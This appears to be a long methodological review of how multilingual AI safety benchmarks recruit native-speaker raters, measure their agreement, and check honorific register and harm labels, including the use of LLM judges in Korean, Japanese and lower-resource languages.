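Questions about grammar tend to produce better agreement than questions about what is suitable. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, rated texts from collections used to train language models. All three had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. These are their kappas:

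| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the text have identifiable features of the dialect? | 0.747 |
| Does a native speaker seem to have written it? | 0.619 |
| Does a human seem to have written it? | 0.581 |
| Is it appropriate for a language model to generate? | 0.188 |
| Does it present a stereotyped or harmful picture of the dialect or its speakers? | −0.021 |

The raters largely agreed on whether a text contained the dialect, but they agreed no more often than chance about stereotypes. Deas and colleagues attribute this to the raters' personal perspectives. The selection of texts may also explain part of the drop in agreement. The raters answered the questions about nativeness, appropriateness and stereotypes only for texts that seemed human and had dialect features. If most of those texts received the same answer, kappa could be low even with few disagreements.

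Whether a text is appropriate for a language model to generate is also a different question from whether it is appropriate between two particular people. The study by Mukherjee and colleagues offers a closer parallel. Its Hindi speakers agreed less on which honorific form they would use than on which one an article used. That drop in agreement is much smaller, perhaps because they were choosing between two familiar forms instead of judging a text's social effects.

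The preposition study by Schneider and colleagues found the same tendency in an unrelated task. Annotators labeled both what a preposition itself means and what role its phrase plays in the scene. In "Vernon works at Grunnings", "at" suggests a place, but the phrase names an employer. Pairs of annotators agreed on 81.3% of the meanings and 74.4% of the roles, which depend more on context.

A team can expect reliable labels for hae and haeyo, but should plan for disagreement over whether haeyo suits a chatbot. If seven of ten raters accept a prompt and three find it too casual, the team could report that split, since a majority label of "appropriate" would hide the disagreement.

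### What specialist training adds

The main argument for specialist training is that raters have to explain what they notice. An untrained Korean speaker may feel that a prompt is slightly rude without knowing why. A trained rater can say that it has a polite ending but lacks *-si-*, so the translator knows what to change. Training also helps with sentences that only look inconsistent, such as the pupil's *osyeo*.

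It is less clear how much training raters need. The five annotators in the preposition study ranged from the guidelines' main developer to someone who had learnt the scheme only from the manual. Three were native English speakers. Schneider and colleagues found no obvious link between the annotators' backgrounds and how well they agreed. A good manual may therefore replace close involvement in a project.

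This doesn't show that untrained people would do equally well, because all five annotators were computational linguists with advanced training in linguistics. Five people are also too few to reveal a moderate effect. The average pairwise kappas, 0.733 for roles and 0.799 for meanings, are probably a little too high, because the annotation tool ranked the most likely labels for each preposition, which made chance agreement more common than the kappa calculation accounts for. All five annotators chose the same role for only 119 of 216 items (55%).

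Nor does training settle every question. All the raters of African American Language had studied the subject, and they still disagreed about appropriateness.

No published study seems to have compared trained and untrained native speakers on honorifics in test prompts. Linguists have long argued over whether their intuitions match those of other speakers, but that debate is about grammar, and a grammatical sentence can still be too familiar for a stranger. A suitable study would give the same prompts to linguists, speakers who had only studied the codebook, and speakers with no preparation. Some prompts would contain planted errors of form, so that each group could be scored for accuracy as well as agreement. To check ratings of appropriateness, researchers could compare them with what other speakers write when given the same brief.

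Until someone runs such a study, it makes sense to divide the work. Trained raters can label forms and identify the cause of a problem. Ordinary speakers who resemble the intended users can judge whether a prompt is natural and appropriate.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters can agree perfectly while applying a rule that does not describe how people write. Suppose a codebook says a polite request must contain *-si-*, so *allyeo jwoyo* counts as an error. Two careful raters would mark every such prompt as faulty and reach a kappa of 1.00. Yet Yoon and colleagues include the same kind of request in their examples of how customers address a bank.

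Trained raters may be especially likely to share such a mistake because they have often learnt the same standard grammar. Standard Hindi pairs *aap* with *bataiye*, but many speakers in Delhi say *aap batao*, which combines the formal pronoun with a familiar verb. Around Osaka, people use *-haru*, a mild honorific absent from standard Japanese. A rater who treats the standard as the only correct form would remove these forms from a dataset and might call the result more natural.

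The codebook can reduce this bias by separating "departs from the standard" from "unnatural for this speaker", but checking for the bias requires evidence from outside the group of raters. The team can compare its prompts with messages from real users, or give other native speakers the brief and ask them to write the request. It can also run a manipulation check by asking people who haven't read the brief who they think is writing each finished prompt, and to whom. If most of them imagine a teenager texting a friend, the prompt does not match a brief about an adult customer, no matter how closely the raters agreed.

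### Disagreement by age, region or gender

Some disagreement comes from real differences between groups of speakers. Suppose ten raters under 30 and ten over 50 judge a chatbot request that ends in *jwoyo*. Nine of the younger raters accept it, but only three of the older ones do. Overall, 12 of 20 accept it, so a majority vote would label it appropriate and hide that most of the older raters find it too casual.

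Chance alone is fairly unlikely to produce a split this large on one prompt (*p* = 0.02 on Fisher's exact test), but it could produce one or two in a set of 100 prompts. The case for an age difference is stronger if the same groups divide the same way on many prompts of the same kind.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for patterns like this in English datasets of harmful language. One dataset contained 1,500 Reddit comments with 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people. They used a statistical model that gave each rater and each comment its own baseline, then tested whether the raters' traits, the wording of the comments, or combinations of the two predicted the ratings.

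Maurer and colleagues found that no rater trait had a clear effect on its own in either of the two datasets they analysed in full. Older raters did not rate everything in the Reddit collection as more offensive, but hateful words influenced ratings more strongly as raters' age increased. Men and women also responded differently to comments that named people. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so Maurer and colleagues caution against assuming that a finding from one will hold in another.

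Similarly, a rater's age might have no effect on ratings of most Korean prompts but a large effect on ratings of those that lack the honorific suffix *-si-*. A team that compared only the average scores of older and younger raters would miss this.

The separate baselines matter because some people are stricter than others. If a panel has two raters over 50 and one of them dislikes almost everything, older speakers will appear strict as a group. An earlier analysis of the Reddit collection reported effects of raters' traits. Maurer and colleagues did not find these effects, and they suggest the reason may be that their model allowed for differences between individuals.

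With two or three raters per language, a team can't separate the effects of age, region or gender from personal taste, but it can record these traits and avoid choosing raters who are all alike. If all the raters are graduate students in Seoul, their agreement is weak evidence of how a retired person in Busan would judge the same prompts.

### How many raters and items

The number of items determines how precisely a team can estimate agreement. In the example with 60 prompts, the 95% interval for the overall kappa of 0.70 is about 0.55 to 0.85. For the kappa of 0.40 on hapsyo and haeyo, it depends on the number of polite prompts:

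| Polite prompts that both raters label | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| 320 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

With 40 prompts, the raters' true agreement could be anywhere from barely above chance to fairly good. A team that cares about a particular contrast should therefore choose its sample size for that contrast. Adding hae prompts would make the overall kappa look more precise but wouldn't help to distinguish hapsyo from haeyo.

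The number of raters matters more for the quality of the final labels. If each rater labels 82% of the polite prompts correctly, the majority of three raters is right about 91% of the time and the majority of five about 95%. These figures assume that the raters' mistakes are unrelated, which isn't true if they all learnt the same wrong rule.

Checking appropriateness takes more raters because it means estimating the share of speakers who would accept a form. If 60% of speakers accept a prompt, the standard error of the estimate is about 15 percentage points with ten raters and 7 with the 50 that ManyScales plans for each scale. Comparing age groups requires enough raters in each group.

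For a benchmark with 500 requests in two registers, three trained raters could label the form of all 1,000 prompts, and 20 ordinary speakers could judge the naturalness and appropriateness of a random 100. At 30 seconds per prompt for either task, the trained raters would need about 25 hours in total for each language and the ordinary speakers about 17. Bilingual raters would need more time to compare harmfulness. Because the ordinary speakers would judge only a sample, they could miss rare problems. If 1% of the prompts were unnatural, the sample would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

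## What published benchmarks disclose about translators and raters

Readers can judge who translated and checked a benchmark's prompts only from what its developers publish. For most safety papers the question doesn't arise, because they test only English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Yong and colleagues (2025) of nearly 300 safety publications, over 90% of which covered only English. That leaves fewer than 30 in which translators or native raters could matter, and the survey figure doesn't show how many of those describe their raters. An audit by Onuoha and colleagues comes closer to measuring this, but it covers only three languages.

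### An audit of 25 language slices

Onuoha and colleagues examined 21 safety resources in Hausa (spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger), Swahili (East Africa) and French. They separately assessed 25 slices, each consisting of one resource's content in one of these languages, because a dataset may rely on native writers in one language and unchecked machine translation in another. One slice comes from the Marx and Dunaiski study, which Onuoha and colleagues treat as a re-test of existing prompts rather than a separate dataset.

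For each slice, the auditors completed a 31-field form, including who produced the text, whether native speakers reviewed it, and the annotators' number, background and level of agreement. They checked their entries against the paper's methods section, the dataset's web page and the released files, which corrected several early mistakes. For example, outside descriptions had suggested that two datasets were written by native speakers, but their methods sections described machine-translated English prompts.

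Only one person assessed each slice, and the team did not measure agreement among its own assessors. It acknowledges that this is awkward in an audit that looks for missing agreement figures.

| Language | Native | Transcreated | Translated | Synthetic | Total slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Swahili | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| French | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

"Native" here means that the text was written or collected in that language. Hausa has five native slices, but three are social media posts labelled for hate or offensive speech, a fourth has no harm labels, and the fifth has only 14 test prompts. No native slice in Hausa or Swahili covers self-harm or sexual content, so testing for those harms in either language depends on translation.

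Not all benchmark prompts are both written and reviewed by native speakers. One native speaker wrote a set of 14 Hausa prompts, and no other native speaker reviewed them. In TukaBench, a benchmark for African languages, native speakers edited Hausa prompts that had been machine-translated from English. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains 300, so a check reported in the paper may concern prompts that users can't download.

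### Missing agreement figures

Only six of the 25 slices have a published agreement figure for that language's own labels. Two are for Hausa (0.66 and 0.75), three are for Swahili (0.13, 0.55 and 0.55), and one is for French. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports the French figure as about 0.47.

Agreement is therefore lowest in Swahili, even though Hausa has the fewest resources. But the Hausa figures use a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement as if raters used every label equally often. Like Gwet's AC1, this version gives higher values than Cohen's kappa when one label dominates. Two of the Swahili figures also come from overlapping collections of tweets, so they are not fully independent.

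The kappa of 0.13 comes from a project that recruited local fact-checkers in Kenya to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the raters, because the project designed the categories for comparisons between countries. That is plausible, though an uneven mix of labels could also have lowered kappa.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason not to measure agreement between annotators. Measuring it requires at least two people to read the same text, and repeated exposure to abusive material can harm them. A collection of offensive Hausa posts omits agreement for this reason. Onuoha and colleagues don't consider this negligent, but they point out that it leaves the languages with the fewest available annotators the least verified. They recommend that papers disclose when agreement was not calculated, explain why,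 and describe the check that replaced it.

A second rater could also label only a random sample. Double-labelling 100 of 1,000 posts adds 10% to the reading but gives a less precise estimate of agreement between raters. Raters who check register could begin with harmless prompts translated under the same instructions, which would show the translators' default register without exposing anyone to abuse. Someone would still have to read a sample of the harmful prompts to check whether they follow the same pattern.

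### One pipeline, two languages

The audit's most informative comparison is between Hausa and Swahili in UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages. Experts wrote queries in English, language models generated policy documents and conversations from those queries, and the developers machine-translated the documents and conversations. They used the same models, translation step and automatic quality score for both languages, and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

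| Language | Policy documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 66.37 | 93.31 |
| Swahili | 93.30 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policy documents scored below the developers' own threshold but remained in the release. The Hausa conversations passed easily, so the system did not fail at Hausa in general. The four scores average 87.5, so reporting only the average would have hidden the failure.

Onuoha and colleagues conclude that the comparison isolates the quality of translation and validation, since the rest of the procedure was identical. But the automatic score might also work less well on formal Hausa documents than on Swahili ones, which would explain part of the gap. More human checking could have settled this. One native speaker per language reviewed 20 sampled pairs of texts, and even if all 20 were sound, up to about 14% of the rest could have been faulty.

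### Not reported and not done

A missing agreement figure can mean that nobody measured agreement, or that somebody did and left the result out of the paper. The paper for RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, prints one overall kappa and shows the separate languages only as unlabelled heat maps, while the values are in its online files. The audit counts the French and Swahili slices of RTP-LX among the 19 without a printed figure, although the developers clearly measured agreement.

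Silence about register is even harder to interpret. A reviewer may have rejected a Korean prompt as unnatural because of its verb ending without recording the reason, so if a paper doesn't mention register, readers can't tell whether the raters considered it. Fukui is clearer, stating that no native speaker reviewed the translated scenes.

The audit cannot show how honorific languages fare, because none of its three languages requires speakers to choose among speech levels as Korean does. The audit form has fields for dialect, script and language mixing, but none for register, so it doesn't even record whether a French prompt uses *tu* or *vous*.

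### Four benchmarks with Korean or Japanese prompts

Four other projects provide some evidence on Korean and Japanese. *PolyGuard* is a classifier that labels prompts and responses as harmful or safe in 17 languages, published with its training and test data. *XL-SafetyBench* has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, including South Korea, Japan and India. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tests models that accept images as well as Korean text. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,800 sensitive Japanese questions with reference answers.

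| Benchmark | Origin of prompts | Raters | Items checked | Agreement | Language criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyGuard* | mostly machine translation from English | three per item, fluent in both languages | 50 per language | separate figures for 16 languages | overall translation quality; no question on register |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | language models writing in the local language | two native speakers per country | candidates at four stages | averages over ten countries | naturalness; register not listed separately |
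| *KSAFE-MM* | adapted English prompts, and model-written prompts on Korean topics | native-speaking authors, plus three outside researchers | 110 by the outside researchers | kappa of 0.63 between people and LLM judge, on responses | fluency and cultural accuracy of translations |
| *AnswerCarefully* | people writing in Japanese | three per model response | responses to 183 questions | correlations of 0.67 to 0.70, on responses | response scale covers safety and helpfulness |

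The last two rows report agreement about responses, which says nothing about whether the prompts were well worded.

### Translated prompts in *PolyGuard*

Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. All listed both English and the target language as a first, primary or fluent language, so some may not have been native speakers. Each person scored translation quality from 0 to 100, then labelled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. Raters did not score register separately, though they could have lowered the quality score for an unsuitable verb ending.

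| Language | Translation score | Raters' agreement on the English | Raters' agreement on the translation | Match between the majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.72 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 81.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Japanese | 76.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Average of 16 languages | 80.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha values. The paper's text gives an average of 0.46 for agreement among raters, but its figures for the 16 languages average 0.41. Raters disagreed about as much over the English texts as over the translations, so most of the disagreement was probably about what counts as harmful.

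The last column compares the majority label for the English with that for the translation. If about half the items were harmful, a value of 0.96 means the label changed for one of the 50 items, and 0.76 means it changed for six. Across the other 15 languages, the label changed for roughly 2% of items, so six in Japanese is unlikely to be due to chance. The real number could be higher, because each rater saw both versions and may have tended to give them the same label.

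Japanese also had the lowest translation score of the 16 languages. Poorly chosen honorifics might have contributed, but Korean has an equally elaborate honorific system and scored slightly above average. Kumar and colleagues also translated the training data with different software, using NLLB for Japanese and another system for Korean. NLLB cannot be the whole explanation either, since it also translated the Hindi training data, and Hindi had the highest score. For all these languages, the software split each training text into pieces and translated them separately, which can produce the kind of register clash that Voita and colleagues found in film subtitles.

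The overall averages of 81 for quality and 0.94 for matching labels give no hint of the Japanese result.

### Prompts written in Korean and Japanese

*XL-SafetyBench* sets stricter requirements for its raters. All 20 are native speakers who have lived in the country for at least 15 years, hold a degree, and have expertise in one of six accepted fields. Linguistics is only one of these, so a rater could qualify through law or computer science without any training in grammar.

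The two raters for each country worked independently, and either could remove an item by objecting to it. On yes-or-no questions, they agreed on between 92.7% and 98.1% of items, depending on the question. Both answered yes for over 90% of items, so on the question with the least agreement, they disagreed on 7.3% and both answered no for less than 2.7%. Most items rejected on that question therefore had only one objector, and a single rater per country would have let many of them through.

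One of these questions was whether a native speaker could plausibly have produced the query, given its grammar, vocabulary and cultural references. The paper's summary of the criteria does not mention register, but the full instructions, which the developers released separately, may have given the raters guidance on it.

The naturalness check covered 150 short queries per country. An automated procedure then turned each query into three disguised versions, producing the 450 prompts per country that models receive. The paper states that two native speakers reviewed every final item, but none of the four rating stages it describes covers the disguised versions. Register can change during this disguising step. In the printed Korean example, the short query ends in *allyeo jwo*, the hae form used in the station request, while the disguised version is a formal letter.

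*XL-SafetyBench* also includes 15 scenarios per country on hierarchy and forms of address. Each contains a deliberate social mistake, which the model must identify to pass. These scenarios need a register check more than most, because an accidental honorific error in the prompt could cause the model to miss the intended mistake.

*KSAFE-MM* contains 14,135 items. Kim and colleagues adapted 1,650 of them from an English benchmark, and language models wrote the rest from topics the team had gathered from Korean sources. Native Korean speakers among the authors inspected the material. Three other native speakers from the same university department, who had not helped build the benchmark, rated the cultural validity of 110 items, less than 1% of the total.

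The original queries on Korean topics follow three templates, which may also determine their verb endings. Kim and colleagues built a Japanese benchmark with the same procedure, so the templates could make the Korean and Japanese sets differ in register.

*AnswerCarefully* uses no translation. Contracted annotators and members of the research group behind the dataset wrote the questions in Japanese, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). Nobody told the contracted annotators to include local content, but 27% of the collected questions contain some.

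Three annotators scored models' responses from 1 (a major safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). The published correlations show that they ranked responses similarly, not that they gave the same scores. A rater who always scored one point lower than a colleague would correlate perfectly with that colleague but call some safe responses unsafe. In their comparison of 12 models, Suzuki and colleagues dealt with this by having the person who wrote the guidelines decide whenever scores differed by two or more points or fell on opposite sides of the safety boundary.

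Two of the printed questions end in *oshiete* ("tell me") and *nagashite* ("circulate"), both casual forms without *kudasai*. Many Japanese users may well address a chatbot this way.

Suzuki and colleagues have since added English translations so that teams elsewhere can adapt the questions. The English doesn't show that these requests are casual. The new version has a field for translation notes that could record this, but the field is empty in the printed example.

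## Whether language models can judge register and harm in place of native speakers

Native speakers are expensive to hire and, for some languages, hard to find, so many teams use language models as judges instead. An LLM judge might check whether a translated prompt has the intended register or whether a model's response is harmful. Doing one of these tasks well is poor evidence that a judge can do the other, because register in Korean can depend on the last syllable of a verb, while harm depends mostly on what a response tells the user.

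Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, point out that Japanese honorifics require knowledge of social relationships as well as forms. An LLM judge of register therefore needs both, as a human rater does.

### Checking Korean verb endings

Jeong and colleagues instructed in-car assistants to answer in hae, haeyo or hapsyo, and used LLM judges to check whether each answer kept to the assigned level. The judges often confused haeyo with hapsyo. The assistants also confused the two in their answers, so a team that uses the same model to translate prompts and check their register may miss the error.

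The researchers then added a check of verb endings. A small language model splits the answer into sentences, and a rule compares the end of each sentence with the assigned level. If the level is hapsyo and a sentence ends in *-yo*, the answer fails. Answers that pass go on to the LLM judge.

The table shows how often each method matched the majority of three human annotators. The figures for LLM judges are averages over eight candidates. The last column is calculated from the published numbers of unanimous and split votes.

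| Assigned level | Answers | Saying "yes" every time | LLM judge alone | LLM judge with ending check | One human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hae | 101 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| haeyo | 96 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| hapsyo | 54 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

For hapsyo, the average LLM judge did worse than a judge that rejected every answer, which would have scored 0.61. Three of the eight scored 0.39, so they probably approved every answer. GPT-5-mini, one of the three judges in the final panel, rose from 0.48 to 1.00 with the ending check.

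Overall agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.94, close to that of a single annotator. The annotators' figures are slightly inflated because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The gain could be smaller on new text, since Jeong and colleagues found the problem and measured the improvement on the same examples.

The rule requires the assigned level as an input, so it can't determine which level a prompt should have. It also can't detect a missing *-si-*, because *juseyo* and *jwoyo* both end in *-yo*. Its lists for hae and hapsyo both include *-da* and *-kka*, so the LLM judge has to distinguish those levels. A keyword fragment may have no verb ending for the rule to check.

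Other languages would need different rules, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge. A Hindi rule would have to cover both the pronoun and the verb, and its designers would have to decide whether *aap batao* counts as an error.

### Scoring a whole Japanese email

In *JaSocial*, Liu, 石垣 and colleagues (2025) designed an automatic score for how well a Japanese email suits its situation. They selected 1,200 emails, 200 for each of six relationships: teacher to student, employee to subordinate, student to professor, employee to superior, student to friend, and employee to colleague. Each sentence has tags for its function, such as thanking or requesting, and for its type of language: respectful, humble, polite or informal.

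In this design, classifiers trained on the tagged emails analyse an email written by a language model. They estimate who is writing to whom, what share of the sentences serves each function, and what share uses each type of honorific. The score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of how closely these estimates match what is typical for the situation. For example, a student's enquiry to a teacher should consist mainly of requests and thanks and use mostly humble forms.

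An email can have the right percentages of honorific forms and still contain a serious mistake. For example, an email to a professor might use one respectful verb for what the professor does (*nasaru*) and one humble verb for what the student does (*itasu*). Swapping the verbs would leave the percentages unchanged, but the email would then lower the professor and honour the student. The classifier that estimates the relationship might detect the swap. A suitable but unusual email could also lose points for differing from the typical one.

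The 2025 paper left the classifiers to be built and tested in later work. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues have since released the annotated emails and evaluation code for *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026). A benchmark team could test its own LLM judge by asking it who is writing to whom in each email and comparing its answers with the known relationships. The emails cover six relationships, but none involves a person writing to a chatbot.

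### Responding to the situation and choosing the right form

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's preferred honorifics depend on who is speaking to whom. The test, J-PragEval, has 56 honorific items, each with two versions of a scenario and two possible continuations. Braun compared the probabilities the model gave to the continuations. TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, changed its preference with the scenario on 93% of the items.

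This shows that the model responds to the situation, but not that it chooses the right form. A model that always switched to the wrong register would score 100%. Accuracy is much lower, at 55% for one version of the scenarios and 34% for the other.

These figures are also inconsistent with the 93%. If the right continuation depends on the scenario, a model that switches its preference on an item gets both versions right or both wrong, so the two accuracies could differ by at most seven points. If the same continuation is right in both versions, the model could have switched on at most 89% of items. Braun adjusted the probabilities for continuation length, but may have done so for only one of the two measures.

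The answer key is also uncertain. Braun wrote the items by hand with the help of reference works, and independent annotation by native speakers is planned for the next release. Until that is done, a model's apparent mistake could be a mistake in the key. The items already carry agreement values averaging at least 0.97, but these can't replace labels from independent raters.

In another J-PragEval task, on polite refusals, the indirect refusals were longer than the direct ones, so the results partly reflected length. Native speakers could easily miss this flaw because each refusal could still sound natural when read alone.

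### How non-native wording affects a judge

Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, compared emails by learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewrites of the same emails. The writers asked for a recommendation letter or more time, or declined a request. 1,536 native speakers each read one email and rated its writer on nine five-point scales measuring fluency, status (for example, "competent") and solidarity (for example, "considerate"). Six language models rated 145 complete pairs of emails. Neither the people nor the models were told anything about the writers.

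Human raters scored the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95, 0.62 and about 0.22. All six models rated the learners lower on all three measures, but their solidarity gaps were all smaller than the human raters'.

The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language, while the human ratings showed no reliable difference. Orita and colleagues suggest that models' ratings depend more on the text and less on the writer as a person. The contrast may also be partly statistical, because each email had only about four human raters, whose standards varied, whereas each model gave a single repeatable rating. This made small differences easier to detect in the models' scores.

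Register may also explain some of the gaps. The native speakers who rewrote the emails could have changed the honorifics along with the grammar, and Orita et al. acknowledge that subtle register differences may remain. A student who leaves out an expected honorific when asking for a recommendation letter might well seem less considerate. The study therefore can't separate a penalty for non-native grammar from a penalty for unsuitable register.

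If an LLM judge marks down non-native wording, it may also mark down translated text, which can be awkward in similar ways. For example, suppose a judge scores the helpfulness of 100 English and 100 Korean answers, and a team counts a 4 or 5 as helpful. In each language, 60 answers deserve a 4 and the rest a 3. If half of those 60 Korean answers sound like translations and the judge takes a point off each, the team will report 60% of English answers as helpful but only 30% of Korean ones, although their content is equally good.

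The same tendency could lead the judge to rate harmful answers as milder if it treats clumsy instructions as less usable. Orita and colleagues did not test translations or safety judgements, so both effects remain hypothetical. A team could test for them by having native speakers rewrite some of the awkward answers without changing their content, then comparing the judge's scores for the two versions.

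### Judging harm before and after translation

Jeong and colleagues' three-judge panel judged harm fairly well in Korean without any special rule. They compared its judgments with human labels for 31 answers to harmful requests. The panel accepted every answer that the annotators considered appropriate, but also about three of the 17 that they considered inappropriate. Such errors make a model look safer than it is, although 31 examples are too few to estimate how often they occur.

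If a judge handles a language less well, a team can translate the responses into English and have the judge label them again. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, which tested ten models that could fetch web pages. The models received 296 harmful requests in seven languages. On average, they fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Measuring these fetch rates requires no judge, because software records whether a model used the tool.

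Measuring harmfulness required a judge, so GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. To test these labels, the team translated samples of answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o score them again under the same instructions. Some samples came from requests written in the same language as the answer, and others came from English requests that the model had to answer in another language.

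| Sample | Answers | Same label | Harmful in the original | Harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo request | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili request | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao request | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole request | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Required Igbo answer | 169 | 85.8% | 47.9% | 57.4% |
| Required Swahili answer | 171 | 90.1% | 49.7% | 49.1% |

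The shifts towards "harmful" were statistically reliable in both Igbo samples and in the sample with Swahili requests. The team balanced the samples by their original labels, so the percentages don't show how common harmful answers were overall.

GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in Igbo and Swahili that it recognised in English. But the translation could also have made the answers seem more harmful, for instance by turning garbled instructions into clear ones. Nawal and colleagues translated some of the answers with a second system as well. For the Igbo requests, GPT-4o labelled the two English versions of an answer differently in 27% of cases.

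A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the answers in the original Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages. This suggests that GPT-4o's original labels were too strict, whereas the translation results suggested they were too lenient. No native speaker labelled the answers in these languages, so nobody knows which is right. In the Safety Cost study, rejudging Chinese, Korean and Thai answers in English made little difference, but that result may not hold for languages with much less training text.

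A response labeled "not harmful" can also be a failure to answer rather than a refusal. Nawal and colleagues used another model to classify the non-harmful responses of four small models that were required to reply in Chinese or Hindi. It classified 40% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as unusable answers or complaints about the language. For Igbo and Swahili, the figures were 17.9% and 79.2%. Nobody checked these classifications against human labels.

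### What one native annotator can establish

Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with native speakers in English, Chinese and Hindi. One graduate student per language scored 400 answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Language | Same score from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 0.720 |
| Chinese | 81% | 0.746 |
| Hindi | 78% | 0.734 |

One annotator is enough to show when a judge fails badly in a language. GPT-4o's scores would not have followed the student's this closely if it couldn't read Hindi. With 400 answers, the 78% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but it measures agreement only with this student.

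GPT-4o's rate of agreement with one native Hindi speaker doesn't show how often the judge is wrong. If two Hindi speakers would give the same score 80% of the time, GPT-4o agrees with a native speaker nearly as often as another native speaker would. If they would agree 95% of the time, GPT-4o agrees much less often than a native speaker would. Having a second annotator score even 100 of the 400 answers would help distinguish these cases.

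Comparing the languages is even harder, since each language's figure depends on a different annotator. GPT-4o matched the English annotator more often than the Hindi one, but the Hindi annotator, a student, may have used the scale differently. Weighted kappa, though, is slightly higher in Hindi than in English.

Exact agreement on a five-point scale also counts every disagreement equally, although some matter more than others. If scores of 3 and above count as harmful, confusing a 4 with a 5 doesn't affect the reported rate, but confusing a 2 with a 3 does. A team should therefore also publish how often the annotator and the judge gave scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

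### Dividing the work

These results support using models and rules for repetitive work, and relying on native speakers where the answer depends on the situation or the judge is unreliable.

| Task | Model or rule | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Identify explicit endings | check every prompt | check a sample and any unclear cases |
| Find missing or misplaced *-si-* | flag possible errors | decide whom each verb should honour |
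| Decide whether the register is appropriate | flag unusual prompts | trained raters decide, drawing on ratings by ordinary speakers |
| Label responses as refusals, harmful or other | label every response | check a random sample in each language and settle disputes |

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) divided the work similarly when evaluating explanations in medicine, psychology and cosmology. A language model drafted the criteria, and experts finalized them, leaving about 90% unchanged. A model then applied the criteria, and trained annotators checked 35 examples. The experts may have changed so little because the draft was good or because it influenced them. Native speakers writing a codebook for register could avoid this uncertainty by listing their own criteria before they see a model's suggestions.

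Each language needs its own sample because a judge can make different errors in each. In an invented example, a judge labels 200 of 1,000 English responses and 200 of 1,000 Korean responses harmful. In each language, native speakers check 100 responses the judge labeled harmful and 100 it did not. They confirm 90 of the harmful labels in each language, but among the other 100 responses they find one harmful response in English and five in Korean.

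The estimated attack success rate is (200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.01)/1,000, or 18.8%, in English and (200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.05)/1,000, or 22%, in Korean. The true rates may therefore differ by about three percentage points, even though the judge's rate is 20% in both languages. The standard error of that difference is about two points, too large for a firm conclusion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the responses labelled harmless, and checking 400 of those in each language would reduce the standard error to about one point.

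LLM judges can make the same mistakes, so sending native speakers only the cases on which the judges disagree would save time but miss those shared mistakes. The three judges probably approved all 54 hapsyo answers, including 33 they should have rejected. If so, they agreed on every answer, and native speakers would not have reviewed any of the 33.
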